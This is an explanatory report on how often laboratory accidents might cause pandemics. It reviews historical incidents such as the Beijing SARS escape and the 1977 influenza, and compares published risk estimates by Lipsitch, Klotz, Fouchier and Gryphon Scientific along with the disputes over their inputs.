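# Laboratory-caused pandemics: whether policy can cut the yearly risk, and what auditing and compliance cost

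## What is a laboratory-caused pandemic, and how would one start?

A laboratory-caused pandemic is one that begins with an accident in research on pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease). The term includes accidents during fieldwork and vaccine trials but excludes deliberate releases. Governments try to prevent such accidents by licensing laboratories, inspecting them, and refusing to fund or allow a few kinds of experiment. The question is how much these measures can lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic, and whether the reduction is worth the cost.

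Laboratory-caused pandemics are so rare that nobody can compute a yearly rate from past cases. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 probably came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. That leaves the records of smaller accidents, which are poor. But a pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a probability too small to observe directly can matter a great deal. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter in a World Bank volume, Williams, Lewis and colleagues judge that laboratory accidents and misuse were a minor threat to health in the twentieth century and could become a major one in the twenty-first, but they call every existing assessment extremely tentative. Figures on the subject may be counts of real accidents, simulation results or expert guesses, and it matters a lot which of these a figure is.

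### Containment levels and the words for accidents

Health agencies sort pathogens into four risk groups, as described in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026). Group 1 agents do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease but pose a low risk to the community. Group 4 agents also cause serious or lethal disease, but they endanger the community and usually have no treatment.

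Biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, describe the laboratory rather than the pathogen. A BSL-3 laboratory is separate from other work areas, filters its air, and has double doors with an airlock and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows inwards. BSL-4 is for pathogens that cause life-threatening disease with few or no treatments or vaccines. A pathogen's risk group does not determine the level by itself, because the hazard also depends on what researchers do with the pathogen.

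A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and to which few people are immune. Such pathogens can belong to different risk groups. The SARS virus, for example, is in group 3, which is defined as posing a low risk to the community.

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker catches from material handled at work. An escape happens when a pathogen leaves the laboratory and reaches the community, usually inside an infected worker. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) also counts leaks that never got out of the building, which make up four of its 16 escapes.

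### From one infection to a pandemic

The usual route starts with a worker who catches a pathogen from a needle, a spill or the air. The worker does not notice, or takes the illness for a cold, and goes home. Family, colleagues or hospital staff catch it. Health authorities then fail to find and isolate the contacts quickly enough, and the outbreak grows past the point where they can stop it. Written as a product:

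**yearly risk = laboratories × infections per laboratory-year × chance of onward spread × chance that spread becomes a pandemic**

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The product is the expected number of laboratory-caused pandemics per year, which for numbers this small is practically the same as the probability of one. Policy can act on all four factors, and because they multiply, halving any one halves the risk and halving two cuts it to a quarter.

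| Factor | What it depends on | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | How many sites work with potential pandemic pathogens | Licensing, bans on some experiments, concentrating the work in fewer places |
| Infections per laboratory-year | Training, equipment, choice of procedures | Containment rules, inspections, audits |
| Chance of onward spread | How contagious the pathogen is, how soon anyone notices | Testing and vaccinating staff, quarantine after exposures |
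| Chance that spread becomes a pandemic | Immunity in the population, speed of the response | Disease surveillance, contact tracing, vaccine stocks |

The factors have to describe the same laboratories and the same pathogens. Of the 309 laboratory-acquired infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, 81 per cent involved group 2 pathogens, and half were caused by a single type of salmonella. An infection rate based on these cases is a poor guide to the rate in laboratories that work with dangerous influenza viruses.

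Even the number of laboratories is uncertain, because no complete international register exists. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one count of 110 BSL-4 laboratories and another, from the World Health Organization (WHO), of 43. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2023 survey that found 51 in operation and 18 more under construction or planned. The gap is wider for BSL-3 laboratories. Williams and colleagues give a minimum of 460 worldwide, while the largest count in Garbuglia's review is 3,515, nearly half of them in the United States. The product requires the number of laboratories that hold a potential pandemic pathogen, which is also unknown.

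Cohen's group simulated how an infection caught in a laboratory might spread through a community of 1,000 people, 20 of them laboratory workers. One worker started out infected with a virus that behaved like the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, with each case infecting about two others early on. Without routine testing of the workers, the outbreak reached 50 or more infections within 100 days in 42 per cent of runs. It stayed smaller in the rest, even though nobody was immune at the start, because many infected people happen to infect no one. An outbreak of 50 infections is far smaller than a pandemic, and the percentage would differ for another pathogen.

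The chain also leaves out accidents in which a pathogen escapes without first infecting a worker. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, leaked from a British research site through a faulty pipe. If a human pathogen leaked this way, the first infection would be in the community, and any onward spread would start from a person nobody was monitoring.

### Where real accidents stopped

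In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at Birmingham Medical School in England, caught smallpox and became the last person on record to die of the disease. She worked one floor above a laboratory that handled the virus and seems never to have entered it, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022). How the virus reached her is still a matter of conjecture. Containment failed with no identified accident, and health checks on the smallpox researchers would not have covered her. The virus escaped the laboratory but did not cause an epidemic.

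SARS, the coronavirus disease that caused a deadly epidemic in 2003, came out of laboratories in three places soon after the epidemic ended. The first case was a 27-year-old researcher in Singapore. According to WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003), international investigators concluded that the infection most likely came from accidental contamination in a laboratory and found no sign that the researcher had infected anyone else. The SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and Garbuglia's group lists poor records, malfunctioning equipment and badly trained staff among the laboratory's failings.

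In December 2003 a scientist in Taiwan probably caught SARS at work on the 5th, attended a conference in Singapore from the 7th to the 10th, and flew home. He felt unwell on the day he returned, quarantined himself at home and went to hospital six days later, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. He infected nobody either. His flights were less dangerous than they look because people with SARS are not infectious before their symptoms begin, as WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) explains. People without symptoms cause a substantial share of the spread of COVID-19 and some strains of influenza, so the same trip with one of those viruses could have spread the infection.

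The Beijing outbreak of 2004 spread furthest. Investigators traced it to the National Institute of Virology (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006, in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). Staff there had treated SARS virus to kill it and then used it in a laboratory without the containment that live virus requires. Nobody had checked that the treatment worked. A postgraduate student studying a different virus fell ill on 25 March. Her mother, who cared for her, caught the disease and died, and a hospital nurse caught it too. Doctors diagnosed the nurse with a lung infection, then suspected tuberculosis. By the time a test pointed to SARS on 21 April, she had infected five more people: her parents, her aunt and two patients on her ward.

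By then the student had been ill for almost four weeks. Hospitals had treated the patients in open wards at seven sites, and two patients had made long train journeys. The authorities quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province, and no further cases appeared. This chain of infection also broke at the last step, after three generations, but the response that broke it began only when a doctor suspected SARS.

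The investigators found three more infected workers in the same laboratory. One had fallen ill in April. The other two had been ill in February but were identified only later, from their antibodies. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that neither of those two infected anyone, and Liang and colleagues connect no further cases to the April one. So of the six laboratory workers known to have caught SARS in the three cities, one passed it on. Six cases are far too few to estimate how often infected workers pass on a virus, and SARS is unusually easy to contain.

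In the Dutch case of 2022, by contrast, no patient raised the alarm. Routine wastewater tests picked up wild poliovirus type 3, and investigators traced it to a laboratory worker with no symptoms. Williams and colleagues, who list the case in a table of agreed accidents, mention no further infections. The tests caught the infection at a stage when infections normally go unnoticed. Few laboratories have a comparable safeguard, and Cohen's group notes that routine testing of workers without symptoms is not standard practice even at BSL-3 and BSL-4.

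### Why the record is incomplete

Manheim and Lewis collected 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people or animals to a highly dangerous pathogen. The total covers more than human infections from laboratories, because it includes bioterror attacks, alleged weapons tests, cattle with foot-and-mouth disease, and incidents that infected no one. In one of those incidents, test samples containing H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic, were sent to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world in 2004 and 2005.

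Manheim and Lewis expect the true number of accidents to be much higher than the 71 on their list. An earlier review that searched only PubMed, the main index of medical papers, had found three of the 71. Accidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear for their reputations. Many of the American entries are public only because an activist group, the Sunshine Project, asked a large number of universities for records in 2006. Only a fraction of its requests succeeded, and the records it asked for seem to have gone back only to 2003. Manheim and Lewis therefore attribute the scarcity of events before 2003 more to missing records than to safer work.

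More incidents come to light when laboratories must report them. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none led to a death or to infections in others. That is nine times as many incidents as Manheim and Lewis found worldwide over four decades, although most were much less serious. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) found that many countries do not require reports at all.

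Blacksell and colleagues' list covers more pathogens but fewer years. They searched journals, databases and news reports in three languages for the period from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections, including eight deaths, in addition to the 16 escapes. The United States accounts for 238 of the infections, which surely reflects differences in reporting as well as in accidents. One salmonella outbreak among students and laboratory staff accounts for 109. The list includes two SARS infections in China, although antibody tests in Beijing pointed to four. Blacksell and colleagues warn that the data may be only the "tip of the iceberg", partly because nobody can tell a laboratory infection from an ordinary one when the disease is already circulating outside.

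Later searches have found more. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years can hardly explain more than a doubling, so the count must depend heavily on how and where one looks. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, is the longest compilation. It covers 1,126 incidents, of which 148 became outbreaks of five or more cases. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that the mistake made in Beijing, failing to kill a pathogen before handling it, had by far the strongest link to outbreaks.

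Those figures don't mean that an accident has a 13 per cent chance of becoming an outbreak, because silent infections are less likely to be noticed and recorded than outbreaks. Williams and colleagues add that very large outbreaks can also be missing from the record, since they are hard to trace to a laboratory and those responsible have every reason to hide the source. The recorded accidents are therefore of middling size, mostly in open countries, and involve pathogens that could hardly have come from anywhere but a laboratory.

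These gaps can make the estimate of yearly risk too high or too low, or leave it unchanged. Suppose 100 laboratories record ten infections in a year, one of which spreads. The infection rate is 0.1 per laboratory-year and the chance of onward spread is one in ten, and their product is 0.01 spreading infections per laboratory-year. If another 90 infections went unnoticed and did not spread, the true rate is one infection per laboratory-year and the true chance of spread is one in a hundred, which gives the same product. Missing infections that did not spread therefore don't affect the estimate, provided both factors come from the same record. The estimate is too high if the infection rate comes from thorough testing and the chance of spread comes from news reports, and too low if the missing accidents include some that spread.

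## What do accident records imply about the yearly risk?

Several researchers have estimated how often pathogen research would cause a pandemic by multiplying accident rates by the chance of spread. Their estimates for a single laboratory range from one pandemic in about a thousand years to one in 33 billion years, even though most of the researchers used the same short list of American infections.

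The estimates grew out of a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 avian influenza virus does not spread easily between people. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his group had altered it so that it passed between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. This was gain-of-function research, meaning any research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Only a small part of it concerns dangerous pathogens. Supporters of the ferret work hoped it would help the world prepare for pandemics, and critics feared that such a virus would escape. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more dangerous, and asked for an assessment of the risks. Most of the figures below therefore apply to a few laboratories working with unusual strains of influenza.

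### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

Most of the estimates begin with US records on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories may hold only after registering with the federal government. Registered laboratories must report losses and accidental releases. An average of 292 laboratories were registered between 2004 and 2010, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, and four of the infections they reported happened at BSL-3. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, divided the four infections by the 2,044 laboratory-years and got 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, or one infection for every 500 years a laboratory operates.

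This measured rate is rough. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. The laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 sites, because nobody has published separate numbers for BSL-3, so the calculated rate for BSL-3 is too low. On the other hand, all four infections involved bacteria, and influenza is a virus. The count also treats each registered institution as one laboratory, though some run several.

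Lipsitch and Inglesby checked the figure against a second record, from the in-house BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time workers per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection every ten years, 50 times the select-agent rate. Few people spend all their working hours inside containment, and this record is older, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

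### Why an escape is not yet a pandemic

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used the same 0.2 per cent to work out the risk from a whole group of laboratories. They classed the four infections as undetected or unreported, and they counted each as an escape because the worker carried it out of the building. A laboratory with a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape in a year has a 99.8 per cent chance of avoiding one. Ten laboratories working for ten years must avoid one 100 times in a row, so the chance of at least one escape is

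**1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.**

Many escapes would not cause a pandemic, because chains of infection often die out by chance, as many did in Cohen's simulated community. In one standard model, a chain dies out with probability 1/R, where R is the average number of people each case infects. Pandemic influenza has an R of about 1.5, so about two chains in three would die out. Even more die out when a few people cause most of the infections, because the first case is probably not one of those people.

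No record contains enough escapes to measure how often an infected worker starts a pandemic, so estimates come from models. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance at 1 to 30 per cent, depending on R, which they varied from 1.4 to 3.0, on whether the worker commutes by public transport, and on whether infected acquaintances go into quarantine in time. Ten laboratories would then have a roughly 0.2 to 6 per cent chance of starting a pandemic over the decade.

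Klotz and Sylvester's abstract gives a much higher worst-case figure of 27 per cent, which is doubtful. It takes its infection rate from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance that escaping foot-and-mouth virus would cause an infection at about 70 per cent over 50 years, or 2.4 per cent a year. Those infections are of livestock, so the rate does not fit a human pandemic. The Department of Homeland Security later cut the 70 per cent more than 600-fold, to 0.11 per cent, and a committee of the National Research Council called the new figure overly optimistic. Klotz and Sylvester's calculation also allows for only one escape. At 2.4 per cent a year, ten laboratories would have two or three escapes in ten years, which would put the chance of a pandemic near 50 per cent rather than 27.

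Lipsitch and Inglesby used a wider range for the chance of global spread, 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying it by the 0.2 per cent gave a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of creating a pandemic per laboratory-year. They assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. Their article first printed a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give 20 million to 1.6 billion, the range in Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. The expected toll is then 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

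These rates cannot apply to BSL-3 laboratories in general. The world has at least 460 of them, and at 0.1 per cent each they would start a pandemic about every two years. Lipsitch and Inglesby meant the calculation only for laboratories that create transmissible, virulent influenza, and offered it as an illustration for others to correct. They named several reasons why the estimate might be too high: such work usually takes place under stricter conditions than ordinary BSL-3, workers can have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might be too low because laboratories in some countries follow weaker standards than American laboratories do.

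### A longer record and fewer laboratories

*The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* (Klotz, 2019) extended the select-agent record to 2017. In accident reports covering 4,067 institution-years, Klotz found ten workers who had carried an undetected or unreported infection out of a BSL-3 laboratory, and four more who might have. The yearly rate per institution is 0.25 per cent counting only the ten, or 0.34 per cent counting all fourteen workers. Klotz also searched papers published since 2012 and found 14 institutions working with the most worrying kinds of influenza, such as avian strains that had gained the ability to spread between mammals. At these rates, the chance of at least one release from those institutions over five years is 16 or 21 per cent.

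Klotz found a far higher rate in a second set of records, 187 incident reports that laboratories sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They contained 13 such infections in 458 institution-years, or 2.8 per cent a year. However, he counted each institution's years only from the year of its first report. Many institutions first reported because somebody had caught an infection, so the count leaves out their earlier years without reports. When he assumed that all 58 institutions had operated since 2004 with no infections before their first report, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent, still about five times the higher select-agent rate. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which is not contagious unless it becomes active. Klotz suggests that laboratories may also take more care with select agents because the FBI helps enforce those rules,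 but he calls the gap a mystery and uses the lower rate.

The rest of his calculation is short. Fourteen institutions have a 3.4 per cent chance of a release in a year. Klotz gives each release a 15 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, a value he chose from a range of 5 to 40 per cent, and the result is 0.51 per cent a year, or about 2.4 per cent over five years. For the death toll he assumes that the virus infects 15 per cent of 7.7 billion people and kills 2 per cent of them, like the influenza of 1918. That makes 23 million deaths, and

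**0.0025 × 0.15 × 23.1 million ≈ 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year.**

If the virus killed only 290,000 people, the low end of a normal influenza year, the expected toll would be 109 deaths. The 80-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how deadly the virus is, and Klotz acknowledges that nobody knows how these strains would behave in people.

His earliest result, reached with Sylvester in 2012, was a more alarming 50 per cent chance of an escape within five and a half years. According to Undark, Klotz now considers that result out of date. Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015) gives the inputs as an escape rate of 0.3 per cent and 42 laboratories that worked with avian influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The estimated escape rate hardly changed between 2012 and 2019. The newer rate with the older count of 42 would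 still give about 43 per cent over the same period, so most of the fall in the estimated risk comes from a narrower definition of which laboratories count.

### How much credit should precautions get?

Fouchier thought that all calculations of this kind ignored how laboratories like his work. He explained that staff in Rotterdam handle the virus through gloves built into airtight cabinets and always work in pairs when handling animals. They are vaccinated against the H5N1 virus they study, and after any possible exposure they take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier assigned each of these measures a number and multiplied the numbers together. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published the same day, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every step.

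| Fouchier's step | Effect on the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No select-agent infection in 2004–2010 involved a virus | Starting rate below 1.4 per 100,000 person-years | The person-years include work on bacteria, and many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Extra containment, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | Multiply by 0.35 | Workers in the accident records often had vaccines too, so this counts the benefit twice |
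| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | An altered strain may resist them |
| Treated workers give off less virus | Divide by 100 | Clinical data suggest a factor of 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | It works only if somebody notices the exposure |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | Divide by 2 | The reason for using ferrets was that they predict spread in people |

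The first four steps give a rate of less than one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers. The last three reduce the chance of onward spread from 5–60 per cent to between 0.00025 and 0.003 per cent. Multiplying the two gives less than one infection that spreads in 33 billion years. Fouchier pointed out that the Earth is only 5 billion years old and called the risk negligible.

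Fouchier's starting rate contains a statistical mistake. He saw no infections in N laboratory-years and took the true rate to be below 1/N. The usual upper limit is 3/N, because a rate that high would still produce no infections 5 per cent of the time. Even if N includes all 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15 per cent, not much lower than the 0.2 per cent he wanted to replace. N should include only the years spent on viruses at BSL-3, a smaller but unknown number, which would raise the limit. Viruses have also infected workers in high-containment laboratories outside the United States, including the SARS cases in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

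Multiplying the later steps causes a bigger problem, because they can all fail together. Drugs and quarantine after an exposure are useless if nobody notices the exposure. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* used a simulation to estimate a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an escape goes wholly undetected. Suppose quarantine cuts spread 100-fold when someone notices the infection and has no effect when nobody does. If 10 per cent of infections go unnoticed, the overall reduction is only about ninefold (0.1 + 0.9/100 ≈ 0.11). More measures that also depend on noticing infections cannot raise it beyond tenfold.

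In other accidents, people skip the precautions because they believe the material is harmless. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, disclosed three incidents in which infectious material had left BSL-3 containment for this reason. One involved anthrax, one Ebola virus, and one an influenza sample contaminated with a dangerous avian strain. The recipients had no reason to take special care, much like the Beijing workers who handled supposedly dead SARS virus. Rozell reports that Fouchier rejected these incidents as evidence because they infected nobody, did not involve engineered avian influenza or did not happen in a laboratory with enhanced containment.

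Fouchier's evidence is that nobody recorded a laboratory-acquired infection during a decade of influenza transmission studies. But if ten laboratories had done such work for the whole decade, an infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year would still leave an 82 per cent chance of no infections, so both sides would expect a decade without one.

More direct evidence is scarce. Researchers in Germany tested some of the workers who might have caught H2N2 influenza from the test samples of 2004 and 2005. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports no sign of infection, which suggests a low risk under controlled conditions. But the group was small, and the study concludes that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory is unknown.

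Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, compared Fouchier's estimate of one infection in a million laboratory-years with the 0.2 per cent from American records, which is 2,000 times higher. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that Klotz had given no scientific justification for adjusting the numbers for safety precautions in any other way. This was a fair objection, because nobody had measured what the precautions achieve. But Fouchier himself had written that no exact figure exists for the effect of individual safety measures, and he had assumed a factor of ten.

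Special precautions surely lower the risk, so the other estimates, which leave them out, are too high for laboratories like the one in Rotterdam. Allowing a factor of ten for containment and another factor of five for drugs and vaccines would lower Lipsitch and Inglesby's range to between 0.0002 and 0.002 per cent per laboratory-year, which is still tens of thousands of times Fouchier's figure.

### The government's own study

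The US government commissioned its assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered its report in 2016. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described the aim as finding how risk changes when researchers work with modified pathogens instead of natural ones. The estimate of absolute risk was secondary and rested on a guess.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes the draft of that report. Gryphon's team knew of no infections in about 100 influenza and coronavirus laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unnoticed, a rate of 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year. In computer models of seasonal influenza, an infected worker had about a 2 per cent chance of starting a local outbreak, which had about a 20 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic, so roughly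 one infection in 250 would cause a pandemic. The team concluded that the 100 laboratories together might cause a pandemic once in 750 to 5,000 years.

According to Undark, the final report estimates one accidental infection in American influenza and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, and again about one pandemic for every 250 infections, which implies a yearly risk of 0.05 to 0.13 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a range of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year from the same report. The upper ends are close, but the lower ends differ more than 20-fold, and neither article explains why. The lower range does at least show how low the modelling's estimates could go.

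Klotz considered the draft too optimistic. He doubted that 100 laboratories, most of them at BSL-2, could have gone 20 years without an infection. A worker with influenza would probably blame contacts outside work, and many infections cause few symptoms. He objected that Gryphon left out the select-agent accidents and the CDC incidents, and often gave no source for its numbers. He also saw no reason to treat a local outbreak as a separate step. In his view, an infected worker could start a pandemic directly with a probability of 10 to 30 per cent, and dropping the step would raise the result 50-fold. That last criticism may go too far, because any pandemic that starts with one worker has to pass through a local outbreak. The 2 per cent chance of a local outbreak is more open to question. It may be fair for seasonal influenza, to which most people have some immunity, but a strain new to everyone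 would spread more easily.

Even with Gryphon's numbers, Klotz calculated a risk he thought unacceptable. In its draft, Gryphon estimated that a laboratory with SARS-level precautions would have about one thirty-third as many infections as a seasonal influenza laboratory. That makes the chance of a pandemic about 0.00002 per cent per laboratory-year. If a pandemic killed about 90 million people, the expected harm would be 16 deaths a year for each laboratory, more than any ethics board would accept in a study on human subjects.

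Gryphon's own staff had little faith in the absolute figure. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that missing data forced them to give a relative measure of risk. They found only one set of human-error measurements from biological laboratories, so they took error rates mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had neither a complete system for recording laboratory accidents nor a count of its high-containment laboratories. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who served on a panel advising the government on the review, told Undark that the team had done a conscientious job but that the study, like most risk analyses, was "essentially unauditable".

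### From American to worldwide risk

Gryphon's figures cover the United States only. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of the relevant research happens there, which means multiplying by four. For accidents this gives

**4 × 0.002 per cent = 0.008 per cent a year, and 4 × 0.1 per cent = 0.4 per cent a year,**

or about 0.08 to 4 per cent per decade. Their published range is twice as high, 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, because they also double the risk to allow for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents. That doubling has no place in an estimate of laboratory-caused pandemics.

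The American share of one quarter is a guess. If it were one half, as one large count of BSL-3 laboratories suggests, the range would fall to between 0.004 and 0.2 per cent a year. Multiplying by four also assumes that laboratories elsewhere have as many accidents per unit of research as American ones, which would understate the risk if their standards are weaker. With the infection rates that Undark reports, the worldwide figure would be 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year.

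Klotz's 0.51 per cent for 14 institutions is close to this, but largely by coincidence, because two differences nearly cancel. Scaled up to the world, Gryphon's figures imply roughly one infected worker every year or two, while Klotz's imply one about every 30 years. But Gryphon gives each infection a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and Klotz gives it 15 per cent. If Klotz is right, a ban on a few kinds of influenza experiment would remove most of the risk he counts. If Gryphon is right, much of the risk may come from the far more numerous ordinary influenza and coronavirus laboratories, which the ban would not cover.

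### Which inputs cause the disagreement

Rozell complained that these estimates used units too different to compare: escapes per laboratory, pandemics per laboratory-year, and infections per worker. The table converts them to a common unit. The last column for Fouchier's estimate counts any infection that spreads, even if it doesn't cause a pandemic, so his interval between pandemics would be longer.

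| Estimate | Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | Chance that the infection causes a pandemic | Laboratory-years per pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1,000–10,000 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, main case | 0.2% | 1–30% | 1,700–50,000 |
| Klotz, 2019 | 0.25% | 15% | 2,700 |
| Gryphon's draft, seasonal influenza | 0.15% | 0.4% | 170,000 |
| Fouchier | Below 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | More than 33 billion |

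The infection rate accounts for little of the disagreement. In four of the five rows the rate is between 0.15 and 0.25 per cent, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them use the same American accident reports and Gryphon's number is a guess. Using the NIH reports would raise the rate about tenfold.

The chance of onward spread matters far more. Modelled estimates of it differ 150-fold between Gryphon's figure and the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Gryphon's is for seasonal influenza, and the others are for strains to which few people would be immune. Immunity accounts for more of the gap than the assumptions about R and how unevenly people infect one another.

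Fouchier's risk estimate is lower than everyone else's almost entirely because he gives more credit to special precautions. He assumes they reduce infections about 570-fold and onward spread about 20,000-fold, which together cut the risk more than ten-million-fold. Vaccine and drug trials support two of the factors behind these reductions, at least for ordinary influenza. The factors for containment and quarantine are guesses.

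Estimates of the yearly risk multiply the rate for one laboratory by the number of laboratories. Klotz used 42 laboratories, then ten, then 14, depending on which pathogens and experiments he included. One part of Gryphon's draft used about 100 American laboratories, and another used about 40 research groups able to do certain gain-of-function experiments. Multiplying a rate for the most dangerous strains by the number of ordinary influenza laboratories would give far too high a result.

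Better data would not settle some of the dispute. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue from the Nuremberg Code of research ethics that scientists may put lives at risk only for benefits they cannot get more safely. On that view, the availability of safer methods matters as well as the size of the risk. After Lipsitch presented his figures at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said he would "prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell thinks Fouchier had a fair point about expected deaths. A 0.1 per cent chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9 per cent chance of one death have the same expected toll, yet few people would treat them alike. Rozell doubted that any single calculation would get the two sides to agree and suggested using risk analysis to find safer ways of doing the same research.

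The research has not gone on long enough to show who is right. Fourteen institutions working for five years amount to 70 laboratory-years, and even on Klotz's figures the chance of no pandemic in that time would be more than 97 per cent.

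## What do past pandemics and forecasters say about the risk?

Multiplying accident rates by the chance of spread requires inputs that nobody has measured well. Two other methods don't need those inputs. One divides the number of pandemics that research has caused by the number of years, and the other asks experts, or people with a good record of prediction, to estimate the yearly risk. Both can include routes that accident records leave out, such as vaccine trials and unreported leaks. But research clearly caused only one past pandemic and may have caused a second, so the first method is a weak guide, and forecasters have little other evidence to use.

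### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China, and soon afterwards in the eastern Soviet Union, before spreading around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under 21 and had mild infections, but so many people caught the virus that an estimated 700,000 died, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957, when another influenza virus displaced it, and reappeared in 1977. The 1977 virus closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so one that had spread unnoticed for a quarter of a century should have looked very different. The simplest explanation is that it had been frozen in a laboratory. In 2006, researchers who had found H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes proposed that migratory birds there were a natural source.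 Two years later, critics showed that the meltwater samples had been contaminated with a laboratory virus.

It is less clear how the frozen virus got out. In 1976 an H1N1 outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, prompted a large American vaccination programme and renewed interest in H1N1 vaccines elsewhere. A Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility may have thawed the old strain in response. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of the weakened viruses used in live vaccines. This fits a vaccine trial in which the virus was not weak enough and volunteers passed it on. But other samples lacked the trait, and a mixture could also mean that the virus escaped while researchers were still developing the vaccine. The mildness of the disease doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because older people were already immune and a weakened virus would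 be mild either way.

Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident. Western scientists avoided the subject during the Cold War to protect their cooperation with colleagues in both countries. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010. Williams and colleagues still list the origin as contested, with a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial as the leading explanations.

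The 1977 pandemic was laboratory-caused under either explanation. Airlocks, inspections and tests of laboratory staff might have stopped an infected worker from spreading the virus, but they would not have prevented an outbreak from a trial that gave people live virus on purpose. None of the estimates from accident records includes such trials.

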